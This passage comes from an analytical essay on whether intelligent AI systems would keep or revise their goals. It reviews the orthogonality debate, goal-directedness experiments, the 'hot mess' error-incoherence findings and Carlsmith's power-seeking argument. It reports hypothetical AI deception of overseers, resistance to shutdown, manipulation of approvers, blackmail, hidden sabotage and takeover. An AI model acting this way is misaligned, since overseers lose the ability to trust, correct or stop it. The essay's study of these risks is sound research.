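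Häggström also denies that human flexibility about goals is a sign of greater intelligence. He thinks people try out different goals partly because they do not clearly know what they want, whereas the paperclip machine knows exactly. His closest human comparison to the machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts wish they did not want the drug, so the comparison also shows that a person can judge one desire by the standard of another.

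### When would the reply fail?

Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning collapses if three philosophical positions are all correct:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, in the sense he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- Moral internalism, again in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth will act on it.

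Häggström calls the combination of moral realism, cognitivism and internalism the Moral Realism Tall Order. If all three hold, the paperclip machine can discover that its goal is wrong and will then abandon it, unless filling the world with paperclips is right. If realism and cognitivism hold but internalism does not, the machine might know that it was doing wrong and continue. Philosophers disagree about all three positions, and Häggström is sceptical of the combination.

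The Tall Order would not guarantee that humans survive, either. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on this might convert all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be very inefficient by that standard. Müller and Cannon think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not advocate it.

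Häggström argues that because a risk is a probability, uncertainty about the Tall Order can lower the risk but cannot remove it. As an invented example, suppose the risk would be 10 percent if the Tall Order were false and zero if it were true. A 30 percent chance that it is true would lower the overall risk to 7 percent.

### Does either side assume its conclusion?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine could not rise above its narrow view and recognise a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so could never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, and that its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer rules out every counterexample, because it implies that any machine that revises its goal had a different goal all along. Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular,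 since it presupposes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

The answer also does not establish which kind of goal real systems have. If training usually produces goals like "make paperclips until you find something worthier", many systems could change course without contradicting Häggström's argument. That argument shows why a machine with a single, clearly defined final goal would protect that goal, but not that developers will build such machines.

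Müller and Cannon make an equally large assumption about the effects of reflection. People do revise their goals, but they draw on many competing values when they do. Somebody brought up to count sand probably also wants company, comfort and approval, and may stop counting because it gets in the way of these. Showing that intelligence itself changes goals would require a case in which an agent revised its goal without relying on anything else it already cared about. Müller and Cannon offer no such case, and it is hard to imagine one.

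Müller and Cannon also describe the orthogonality thesis as a denial of any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. But Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have, not which thoughts. AlphaGo+++ could have every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, and even believe the moral ones, but still aim to win at Go. Only a link between moral belief and motivation would rule this out. Müller and Cannon mention that Kant and others accepted such a link and Hume denied it, but do not argue for it themselves.

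Their charge of equivocation therefore seems weaker than it first appears. Both premises can use "intelligence" to mean the ability to plan, predict and persuade in every domain, including the ability to predict how people reason about ethics. The argument is then invalid only if it lacks a premise it needs, such as one linking the possibility of bad goals to their likelihood. The orthogonality thesis remains true on this reading if a machine could have these abilities without having to change its goals, but no definition can settle whether it could. Defining "general intelligence" to include moral reflection would mean that a machine that plans better than everyone but never questions its goal lacks general intelligence, but it would not make the machine easier to stop.

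### Changing a goal for strategic reasons

A machine that judges every change by its present goal might still have good reason to change that goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine. It threatens to smash the captive and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the captive agrees, the more powerful machine will create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The captive works out that giving up its own goal will lead to more paperclips, so it does.

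In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) identify three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where a machine would want to change its goal. The machine expects the change to advance its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

Promises are a simple example of how a machine can benefit from changing its own goal. Suppose a machine promises to reward Alice if she cooperates. Once she has cooperated, giving the reward no longer benefits the machine, so Alice does not believe the promise and refuses. If the machine visibly changes its goal so that it dislikes breaking its word, Alice can trust it, and both do better. The same method works for less friendly purposes. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent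 that visibly prefers nothing to less than $80 will probably get $80. Two such agents will get nothing, because their demands add up to more than $100.

How much a machine would change its goal depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect a machine that is far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, since it need not worry about how others treat it. With a few strong rivals, it would probably make some changes. Among many closely matched rivals competing to survive, it might give up nearly everything it originally cared about to influence the others. Miller and colleagues therefore reject a strong orthogonality thesis, on which almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, but keep a weaker thesis, on which each combination is possible in some environment.

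Goals can drift a long way like this, even if every step is an improvement by the standard of the goal held at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To make the alliance trustworthy, both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. With invented numbers, the paperclip maximiser's decisions might look like this:

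| Choice | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the goal held at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Join the alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Fight the stronger machine | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Adopt its goal | 0 | 400 | 200 |

The machine joins the alliance because 150 is more than 100, and later gives in because 200 is more than 50. It ends up hating paperclips, and its original goal has failed completely. It could have prevented this by designing its new goal so that the machine would resist any later change that was worse by the old standard, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

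These cases refute the claim that an intelligent machine would never change its goal. But they offer little reassurance about safety, because the changes depend on bargaining power rather than moral insight. A machine that feared its programmers might add their welfare to its goal, and would then really care about them even after it became too powerful to switch off. But only pretending to change would serve its old goal even better, and Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence of this. The protection therefore depends on how well people can check what a machine's goal really is.

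### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

Some critics think a machine with an absurd goal would not be intelligent. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) discusses a scenario in which programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and it rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this. He finds it incoherent to call a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable while supposing it could misread "happiness" so badly.

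Hibbard, who later proposed the finite version of universal intelligence, had made a similar point against Yudkowsky in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered that the problem lay in what the training had rewarded. Even a million examples might not include a molecular smiley face, so the simplest rule that fitted them all might count one as happy. The machine would not judge and correct this rule, because the rule determined its aims.

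Loosemore thinks such scenarios depend on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts were vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete. If its programmers told it that the plan with the jars resulted from a design error, it should take this as strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. He argues that the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

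Rob Bensinger replies that a machine does not have to be malicious, weak or stupid to do harm, because it might understand what its programmers intended without having the goal of fulfilling that intention.

Which of them is right depends on the goal the machine has acquired. If its goal is to do whatever its programmers meant by "happiness", their protest is excellent evidence that the jars would fail, and a machine that ignored it would be unintelligent even by the optimisation definition. If its goal is to increase the number of smiles, the protest is evidence about what the programmers want, but not about how to produce more smiles. Loosemore's argument is strong for machines whose goal is already to do what people mean, but it does not show that training will produce such machines.

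Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* uses an imaginary device to show how a specification can fail without any misunderstanding. The device brings about whatever future its user specifies, and it has an emergency button for users who regret their wish. Every specification gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses the button. In the story, a flaming beam falls from the sky and kills the user as he starts to reach for the button. This satisfies the specification very well, since he never presses it.

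In a similar case, Yudkowsky suggested giving a machine code that checked its plans with the programmers, but warned that the machine might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that had to consult people first would rewire them before asking. It might do so if its goal were to maximise approval, but not if consultation were a rule that every plan had to follow. Designers can try to build in such a rule, though they would also have to define what counts as tampering with the people consulted.

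Loosemore also blames the scenarios on an outdated picture of AI, in which a machine reasons in explicit logical statements and maximises a number. He prefers systems in which many weak constraints act together, as he thinks they do in the brain. He says that about seven billion humans are working examples of such systems, and that there are no examples of a logic-based machine with general intelligence. Modern language models are closer to the systems he prefers, and they usually interpret instructions sensibly, although agents built on them have gone beyond their assigned tasks in tests. In his 2014 paper, he predicted that a machine with an incoherent design would notice the contradiction and make itself safe. In a version for an online forum, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says more cautiously that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

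### Can intelligence exist without values?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the separation between intelligence and goals. He starts with living things, which have to keep rebuilding their own parts to survive. Natural selection has given them many internal mechanisms that steer them away from harmful actions before those actions can kill them. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without finding out whether it is poisonous. In his view, human values grew out of layers of such mechanisms, which often conflict and never combine into a single number to maximise.

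Heylighen argues that the same mechanisms make intelligence possible, because they pick out what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would have roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences to examine, and the real world offers far more possibilities. A machine that ignored everything except its effect on paperclip production would have to consider every possible obstacle, from termites to meteorites, and every way of removing each one. He concludes that such a machine could never become capable enough to exterminate humanity.

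He argues that language models avoid this explosion of possibilities by learning from human writing what usually comes next. They learn human values at the same time, so they complete "Killing innocent people is" with a word such as "wrong". He argues that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. He also thinks that these models have no drive to survive or dominate, because their goals come from users and they do not have to keep themselves alive.

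Heylighen's evidence consists of biological examples, an account of how language models work, and calculations like the one about chess. He reports no experiment of his own. The biological examples make it plausible that values and intelligence developed together in animals, but that doesn't show that the two are inseparable.

The calculation shows only that no machine can examine every possibility. Chess programs beat every human without doing so, while pursuing a single fixed goal. They use rough estimates of which positions are promising, and a machine in the wider world could similarly concentrate on the most likely obstacles. Heylighen anticipates this objection, arguing that such shortcuts tend to work only for particular kinds of problem, and that a general shortcut needs a sense of what matters in each context. But a machine could learn from people what is relevant without sharing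 their aims, as a good confidence trickster understands what his victims value.

His account of language models also conflicts with some of his own examples. He says that human writing is highly unlikely to include criminal plans, yet he describes history as full of wars, coups and poisonings, which historians have written about at length. If models absorb human values from text, they could absorb ambition as well as kindness. He suggests that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends safeguards against this. A model could therefore know human values well and still choose a harmful means.

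David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas go further with their idea of open-ended intelligence. They identify intelligence with the process of self-organisation through which an agent, and what matters to it, take shape, whereas most definitions take an agent and a goal as given and equate intelligence with how well the agent achieves the goal. On their view, measuring how well a system pursues a fixed goal leaves out most of what intelligence is. Their argument is conceptual and generalises from cognitive development. It may describe a growing child better than the optimisation definition does, but it gives no reason to expect that values formed in this way would be good for anyone else.

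### What reflection would have to do

A broader definition of intelligence would reduce the danger only if real machines reflected on their final goals and this reflection changed the goals for the better.

Häggström leaves open how often a machine would reflect on its goals. Developers may have reasons to discourage such reflection, since an assistant that keeps questioning its tasks is less useful. Reflection can also come too late to prevent harm, for example if a machine reconsiders its goal only after seizing a power grid.

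Whether reflection would change a machine's goals probably depends on how definite they are. A machine with one precise goal has a strong reason to keep it, while a system with many vague or conflicting goals, like a person, has more room to change them. Häggström reports Stuart Armstrong's suggestion to picture a system's goal as a point that moves over time and ask where it might settle. The point could settle almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but would always end up at objective morality under the Moral Realism Tall Order. If there are several possible resting places, designers would have to find out which are good and start the system close enough to one of them.

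Showing that the changes are improvements would be hardest. People have reflected carefully on their values and reached opposite conclusions, and Miller and colleagues' strategic machines change their goals in whatever direction gives them an advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of machines reflect on their goals in time, that half of these change them, and that half of the changes badly aimed machines make are improvements. Out of 100 badly aimed machines, 20 would then improve. But if 100 well-aimed machines reflected and changed at the same rates, 40 would give up goals their designers had got right.

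*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motivations that matter most for safe instruction-following are those that lead a system to reject opportunities to go rogue. A system that already had those motivations would be more dangerous if it could argue itself out of them, so a designer might prefer some motivations to be immune to reflection.

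## Does the ability to reach many goals imply the steady pursuit of one?

Arguments about whether a machine would revise its final goal rest on the assumption that it has one, but a high universal intelligence score does not establish this. Since the environments supply the rewards, an agent might collect 90 percent of the reward both in a world that rewards building towers and in one that rewards knocking them down. The agent would be highly capable, but we could not infer from its score what it would do with a pile of blocks and no reward.

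The argument that intelligent machines are dangerous depends on more than the ability to reach many goals. A machine that works on any task someone gives it, and stops when told to, has no reason to resist being switched off. It would resist only if it kept pursuing the same goal after its instructions changed.

### Understanding a market without running it

Reason's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that the book's definition treats understanding and acting as one ability. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot drive the car or clear the traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, some means of acting and goals that persist. According to the review, language models only predict the next element in a sequence. Companies turn them into agents by adding components for setting goals and planning,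 which are conventional software that engineers design and can understand.

The claim about conventional software does not fit recent models well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train reasoning models to think in long chains before answering. They do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Some of the planning therefore comes from training, as the prediction does.

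In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply instead that good prediction itself requires steering. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires new theories, which in turn require experiments. A researcher who discovers halfway through building an apparatus that it needs stronger magnets has to change the plan. Even choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, is a kind of steering. Reason answers that this shows only that non-agentic systems cannot make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it still won't control the weather.

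Reason has the stronger argument here, at least logically. Stockfish directs its own computation by selecting which lines of play to examine further, but this changes nothing outside the program. Experiments do change things outside it, but a system could recommend the most informative measurement and leave people to buy the equipment and run the experiment. This would be slower, and some experiments might be too intricate for people to supervise. Neither side estimates how much useful prediction would be lost, which is an empirical question.

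### Services and a Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes a model of advanced AI without a central agent. He describes general intelligence as a property of a large collection of services, each performing some task. One service would develop new services, so the collection could keep growing until it covered everything people wanted done. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

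Drexler uses translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A translator needs broad knowledge of the world, because the right word often depends on what a passage is about, but this knowledge does not give it goals of its own. Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can tightly constrain a system. Engineers who push hard for accurate and cheap translation have a reason to remove anything that doesn't help the system translate. The finished system would hit a very small target, and so exert many bits of optimisation power, without seeking influence over anything else.

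Drexler expects that such services could help people build dangerous agents, empower bad actors and make addictive products. His claim that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value looks weaker now than it did in 2019. An agent is obviously useful to somebody who wants to make money with almost no supervision. By 2025 the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building agents, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). But his conceptual point that great ability can exist outside an agent does not depend on what companies sell.

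Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors wrote that paper to propose an alternative, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" designed to be trustworthy and safe. It would help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. For instance, it might estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule could block the action if that chance was too high.

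People could still make such a system part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most increase a company's profits, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Together, the predictor and this loop would steer towards higher profits, although the predictor's design would not have changed.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

Soares thinks that a system capable of sufficiently hard tasks will also be goal-directed. In November 2023 he argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that an AI's weakness at long projects and its apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he means only the behaviour of returning to some target whatever the obstacles. A blender does not want to blend apples in this sense, but it would if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

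His reason is that nobody can write out a complete plan for a long task in advance. Suppose a biologist plans 20 successive experiments, each with 10 possible results. A plan covering every case would have 10^20 branches, and many of them would require working out the theory behind results that never occur. Using a reasoner that interprets the actual results as they arrive takes far less work. An AI that only answers questions would not avoid the problem. Its useful answers would be either a plan that includes running such a reasoner or one action at a time as observations come in, and in both cases something has to keep adjusting towards the outcome.

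*Misalignment and Catastrophe*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues that some tasks require an AI to be general and goal-directed enough to cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong. Much depends on which tasks these are. Founding a new branch of physics might be one, but comparing research proposals people have already written might not.

Commenting on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" might answer equally well about Y. If its "wants" come from the prompt, a new prompt changes them. The usual arguments about risk assume a stronger sense of "want", in which people cannot control or test what an AI wants. Christiano thinks Soares moves from the weaker, prompt-dependent sense to the stronger one.

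Another commenter describes a way to finish a long project without training any part of the system on the final result. A person reviews each hour of the AI's work on a six-month project and rates how useful it looks. The AI might learn to seek the reviewer's approval without caring about the project. But the commenter warns that this would be less reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of imitating people. Christiano expects systems that earn high reward in many situations to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably goes with it.

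A taxi driver finds a way around closed roads but drives to a different address for each passenger. Soares explains why a system needs similar persistence during a task, but not why it should keep the same goal afterwards. The risk is greatest when a task is long and someone asks the system to stop early, because it might treat the request as another obstacle to get around. Whether it does depends on how developers trained it to respond to such requests, not on how well it finds ways to reach a goal.

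Some evidence supports the correlation Soares describes. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. One adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and three other tests correlated above 0.8. These results are preliminary. Strong models also tend to do well on most tests, so the correlation might reflect general ability more than anything like wanting.

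### What the coherence theorems prove

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to mathematics, in particular to a utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles with known probabilities and whose preferences satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
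- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, replacing B with A as one of the prizes in a gamble makes the gamble better.

The theorem states that one can then attach a number to each outcome, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The supplement to the book puts the lesson more loosely. Anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of beliefs and a utility function. (Since von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, the part about beliefs is closer to a later theorem by Leonard Savage.)

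Aesop's fox is inefficient in this sense. He leaps for some grapes, misses and declares them sour. Later he refuses to pay a rabbit a tiny sum to fetch them. If he wanted the grapes, he should have paid, and if he didn't, he should not have wasted energy jumping. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, but they expect any mind that does a difficult task very effectively to approximate a division into beliefs and preferences.

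Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has pointed out that the theorem rules out little. As with optimisation power, any behaviour looks perfect if one chooses the preferences to fit it. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. The fox maximises utility too, if he values jumping on Monday and snubbing the rabbit on Tuesday. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that no "simple, time-independent" utility function represents the fox, a claim that depends mostly on those two adjectives. The theorem excludes particular behaviour only with an extra assumption that restricts what the agent may care about.

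Even a sensible restriction does not lead to a drive for resources. Drexler observes that trivial agents can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that such agents can employ reasoning of any scope. A system that cared only about the accuracy of its current answer would be coherent, but it would have no reason to acquire computing power for later use. Instrumental convergence requires goals that concern the wider world and the distant future. Developers may well train systems to have such goals, but the danger would then come from that training rather than from the theorem.

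### Weaker kinds of goal-directedness

The theorem describes an ideal, and real systems can fall short of it by different amounts. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts discusses how much this matters in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk). She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function. Every physical agent is at best a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes too much computation.

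Pseudo-agents lie roughly on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a better thermostat that also operates the windows is further along. At the far end is a system that renovates the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks there may be many kinds of useful "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to reach it. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy the house reliably, but it would not look for strange ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

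Grace doubts that customers would always pay for more coherence. If strong maximisers tend to cause damage whenever somebody specifies their goal slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to choose less coherent systems. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concedes that the market would still produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage would fall on people other than the buyers.

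Grace also questions whether systems would make themselves coherent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still run in a circle. She allows that such failed repairs may be rarer than successful ones, but the example shows that pressure towards coherence has limited strength and need not produce a sensible utility function in any given time.

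The household robot is a convincing example because houses are fairly predictable. Soares's biologist is a harder case because reflexes are least useful in situations nobody has seen before. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much valuable work involves such situations.

### How fully do models use their abilities?

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness separately from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

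goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and choosing as well as the model's measuring skill allows would give 17. If its towers average 16.5 centimetres, it has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres and scores 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

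Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing each part of a task separately. They recorded how accurately the model judged a block's height when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would build with the same accuracy. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10 percent, so a careful model would measure several times. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building the towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this in one task. Eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI attempted each task 30 times with 3, 4 and 5 blocks.

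Most models did not use their abilities fully. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure more, but continued after measuring each block once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

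In these tests, greater ability did not always come with greater goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The ranking by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that it is a fairly stable trait. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring to serve that aim, so a low score does not show that a model has no aims. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's responses, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents.

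A newer experiment by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square, and also looked inside the model. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

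Removing the door made the key useless, yet the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model collected it 67 percent of the time. This looks more like a weak habit than the pursuit of a rival goal, because the model nearly always went on to the goal square in the grids without a door. The wrong moves alone might suggest that keys were its goal.

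Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence can help distinguish a model that misjudges where the goal is from one that is heading somewhere else. This result comes from one fairly small model that could see its whole world.

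### Do errors repeat or scatter?

Hägele and colleagues approached the question through mistakes. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes between them. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has bias, while one that spreads its wrong answers over several options has variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. If bias² is 0.02 and variance is 0.08, error-incoherence is 80 percent.

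Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance (their "incoherence"). Because hard questions also take longer, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in most models.

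Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose noisily. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger versions reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

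Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures are likely to be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post from February 2026, disputes nearly every step of this inference. By the paper's measure, a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely "incoherent" although it hardly ever fails, while a rock is perfectly coherent. The post adds that in another model family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. It also argues that the small models in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked skill, not because they had the wrong aim.

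One of the researchers behind the paper agreed with some of these points in a reply, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the result about reasoning length, which the first critique did not challenge. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model was used. This explanation fits the data as well as the original one, but even if it is right, long chains of reasoning will still produce scattered errors in practice.

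The measure can also miss hidden aims. A saboteur who broke a different part of a program each time would produce errors with high variance, even though his purpose never changed. A model whose hidden goal did not affect the test questions would show no error from it. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how mid-2025 models failed at tasks with known answers, but weak evidence about whether any of them had a lasting goal of its own.

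### Accidents or a wrong goal?

If most AI failures were incoherent, they would look like industrial accidents. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an accident can be as deadly as a deliberate attack, but nothing resists the people who clean up, and later failures do not build on it.

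The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer 1 percent of the time, independently at each attempt. A majority vote among three copies would be dangerous only about 0.03 percent of the time. If the system instead gives the same dangerous answer to the same 1 percent of questions, all three copies agree and voting doesn't help. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging more answers reduced variance, as expected, and left bias unchanged. They also note that voting is often impractical for agents because many actions cannot be undone.

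Incoherence would make a long, secret plan to seize power less likely to succeed. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of losing track of the plan at each step, it completes a plan of 1,000 steps only about 37 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to legitimate projects, so developers who want to sell agents for long projects have a strong reason to fix this. Incoherence in a looser sense may not limit power much. One commenter on the forum post thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, yet it is plainly more capable.

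Greater reliability helps only if the system is aiming at the right thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, one from failing to learn the training objective and one from an objective that differs from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was not a serious problem in their own tasks. Where training rewards the wrong thing, however, they worry that the second part would come to dominate as other errors shrink. The hospital system in the earlier example, rewarded for reducing waste, would then run short of medicine more consistently as it improved.

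## Which arguments for AI danger depend on the definition?

Reason accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of putting their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. This amounts to calling their argument a tautology, a statement that is true purely because of what its words mean.

Critics are partly right that the argument for AI danger is true by definition. No experiment could support or refute the claim that whatever steers the world powerfully is powerful. But that claim doesn't imply that anyone will build such a system, or that the system will steer towards something people do not want. Those are forecasts about engineering and training, and they could be false however one defines intelligence.

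The review's own example makes this clear. It points out that markets fit the definition too, since they predict scarcity through prices and steer resources towards the uses people value most, yet they have brought prosperity rather than extinction. A tautology cannot have counterexamples. If markets are one, the definition does not contain the conclusion after all. (Markets are not entirely reassuring, because they also run down things that have no price, such as clean air.)

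Reason's other objections are stronger because they are about facts. A machine that needs experiments to make predictions would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to its actions. Some complex systems also can't be forecast by any shortcut, however fast the computer is. These limits are relevant to whether a machine could win a conflict with humanity. They would be decisive only if they held a machine back about as much as they hold people back, because a machine doesn't need perfect forecasts to beat people who lack them too.

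*Optimization & AI Risk*, a short forum post, comes closer to the kind of argument the review describes. Its summary is "intelligence is optimization, and (too much) optimization is bad." The post defines optimising as squeezing the world into improbable states. A world that someone else has optimised hard, such as a dictatorship, is unlikely to suit you. Even your own wishes can go wrong, as when a genie told to keep you safe locks you in a padded room. But a world without smallpox was also very improbable until people worked to bring it about. The dictatorship is bad because of its target, and the post concedes in a footnote that the fault may lie partly in how someone specifies the goal.

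### Four arguments without the word

One way to test whether an argument depends on the definition is to rewrite it without the word "intelligence" and see which premises are left. Four well-known arguments for AI danger, and one about how quickly capability might grow, remain intact when rewritten this way.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combines the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence with the claim that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" both for what gives the system its lead and for what can go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon think these two uses are confused in the argument. The argument can still be made if "intelligence" is replaced in both places with "skill at planning, predicting and persuading".

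Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had already done most of the rewriting. His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And their picture of the world is accurate enough to include what they would gain from power over humans. He then defends six premises about the years up to 2070:

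1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power with serious effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control.
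6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

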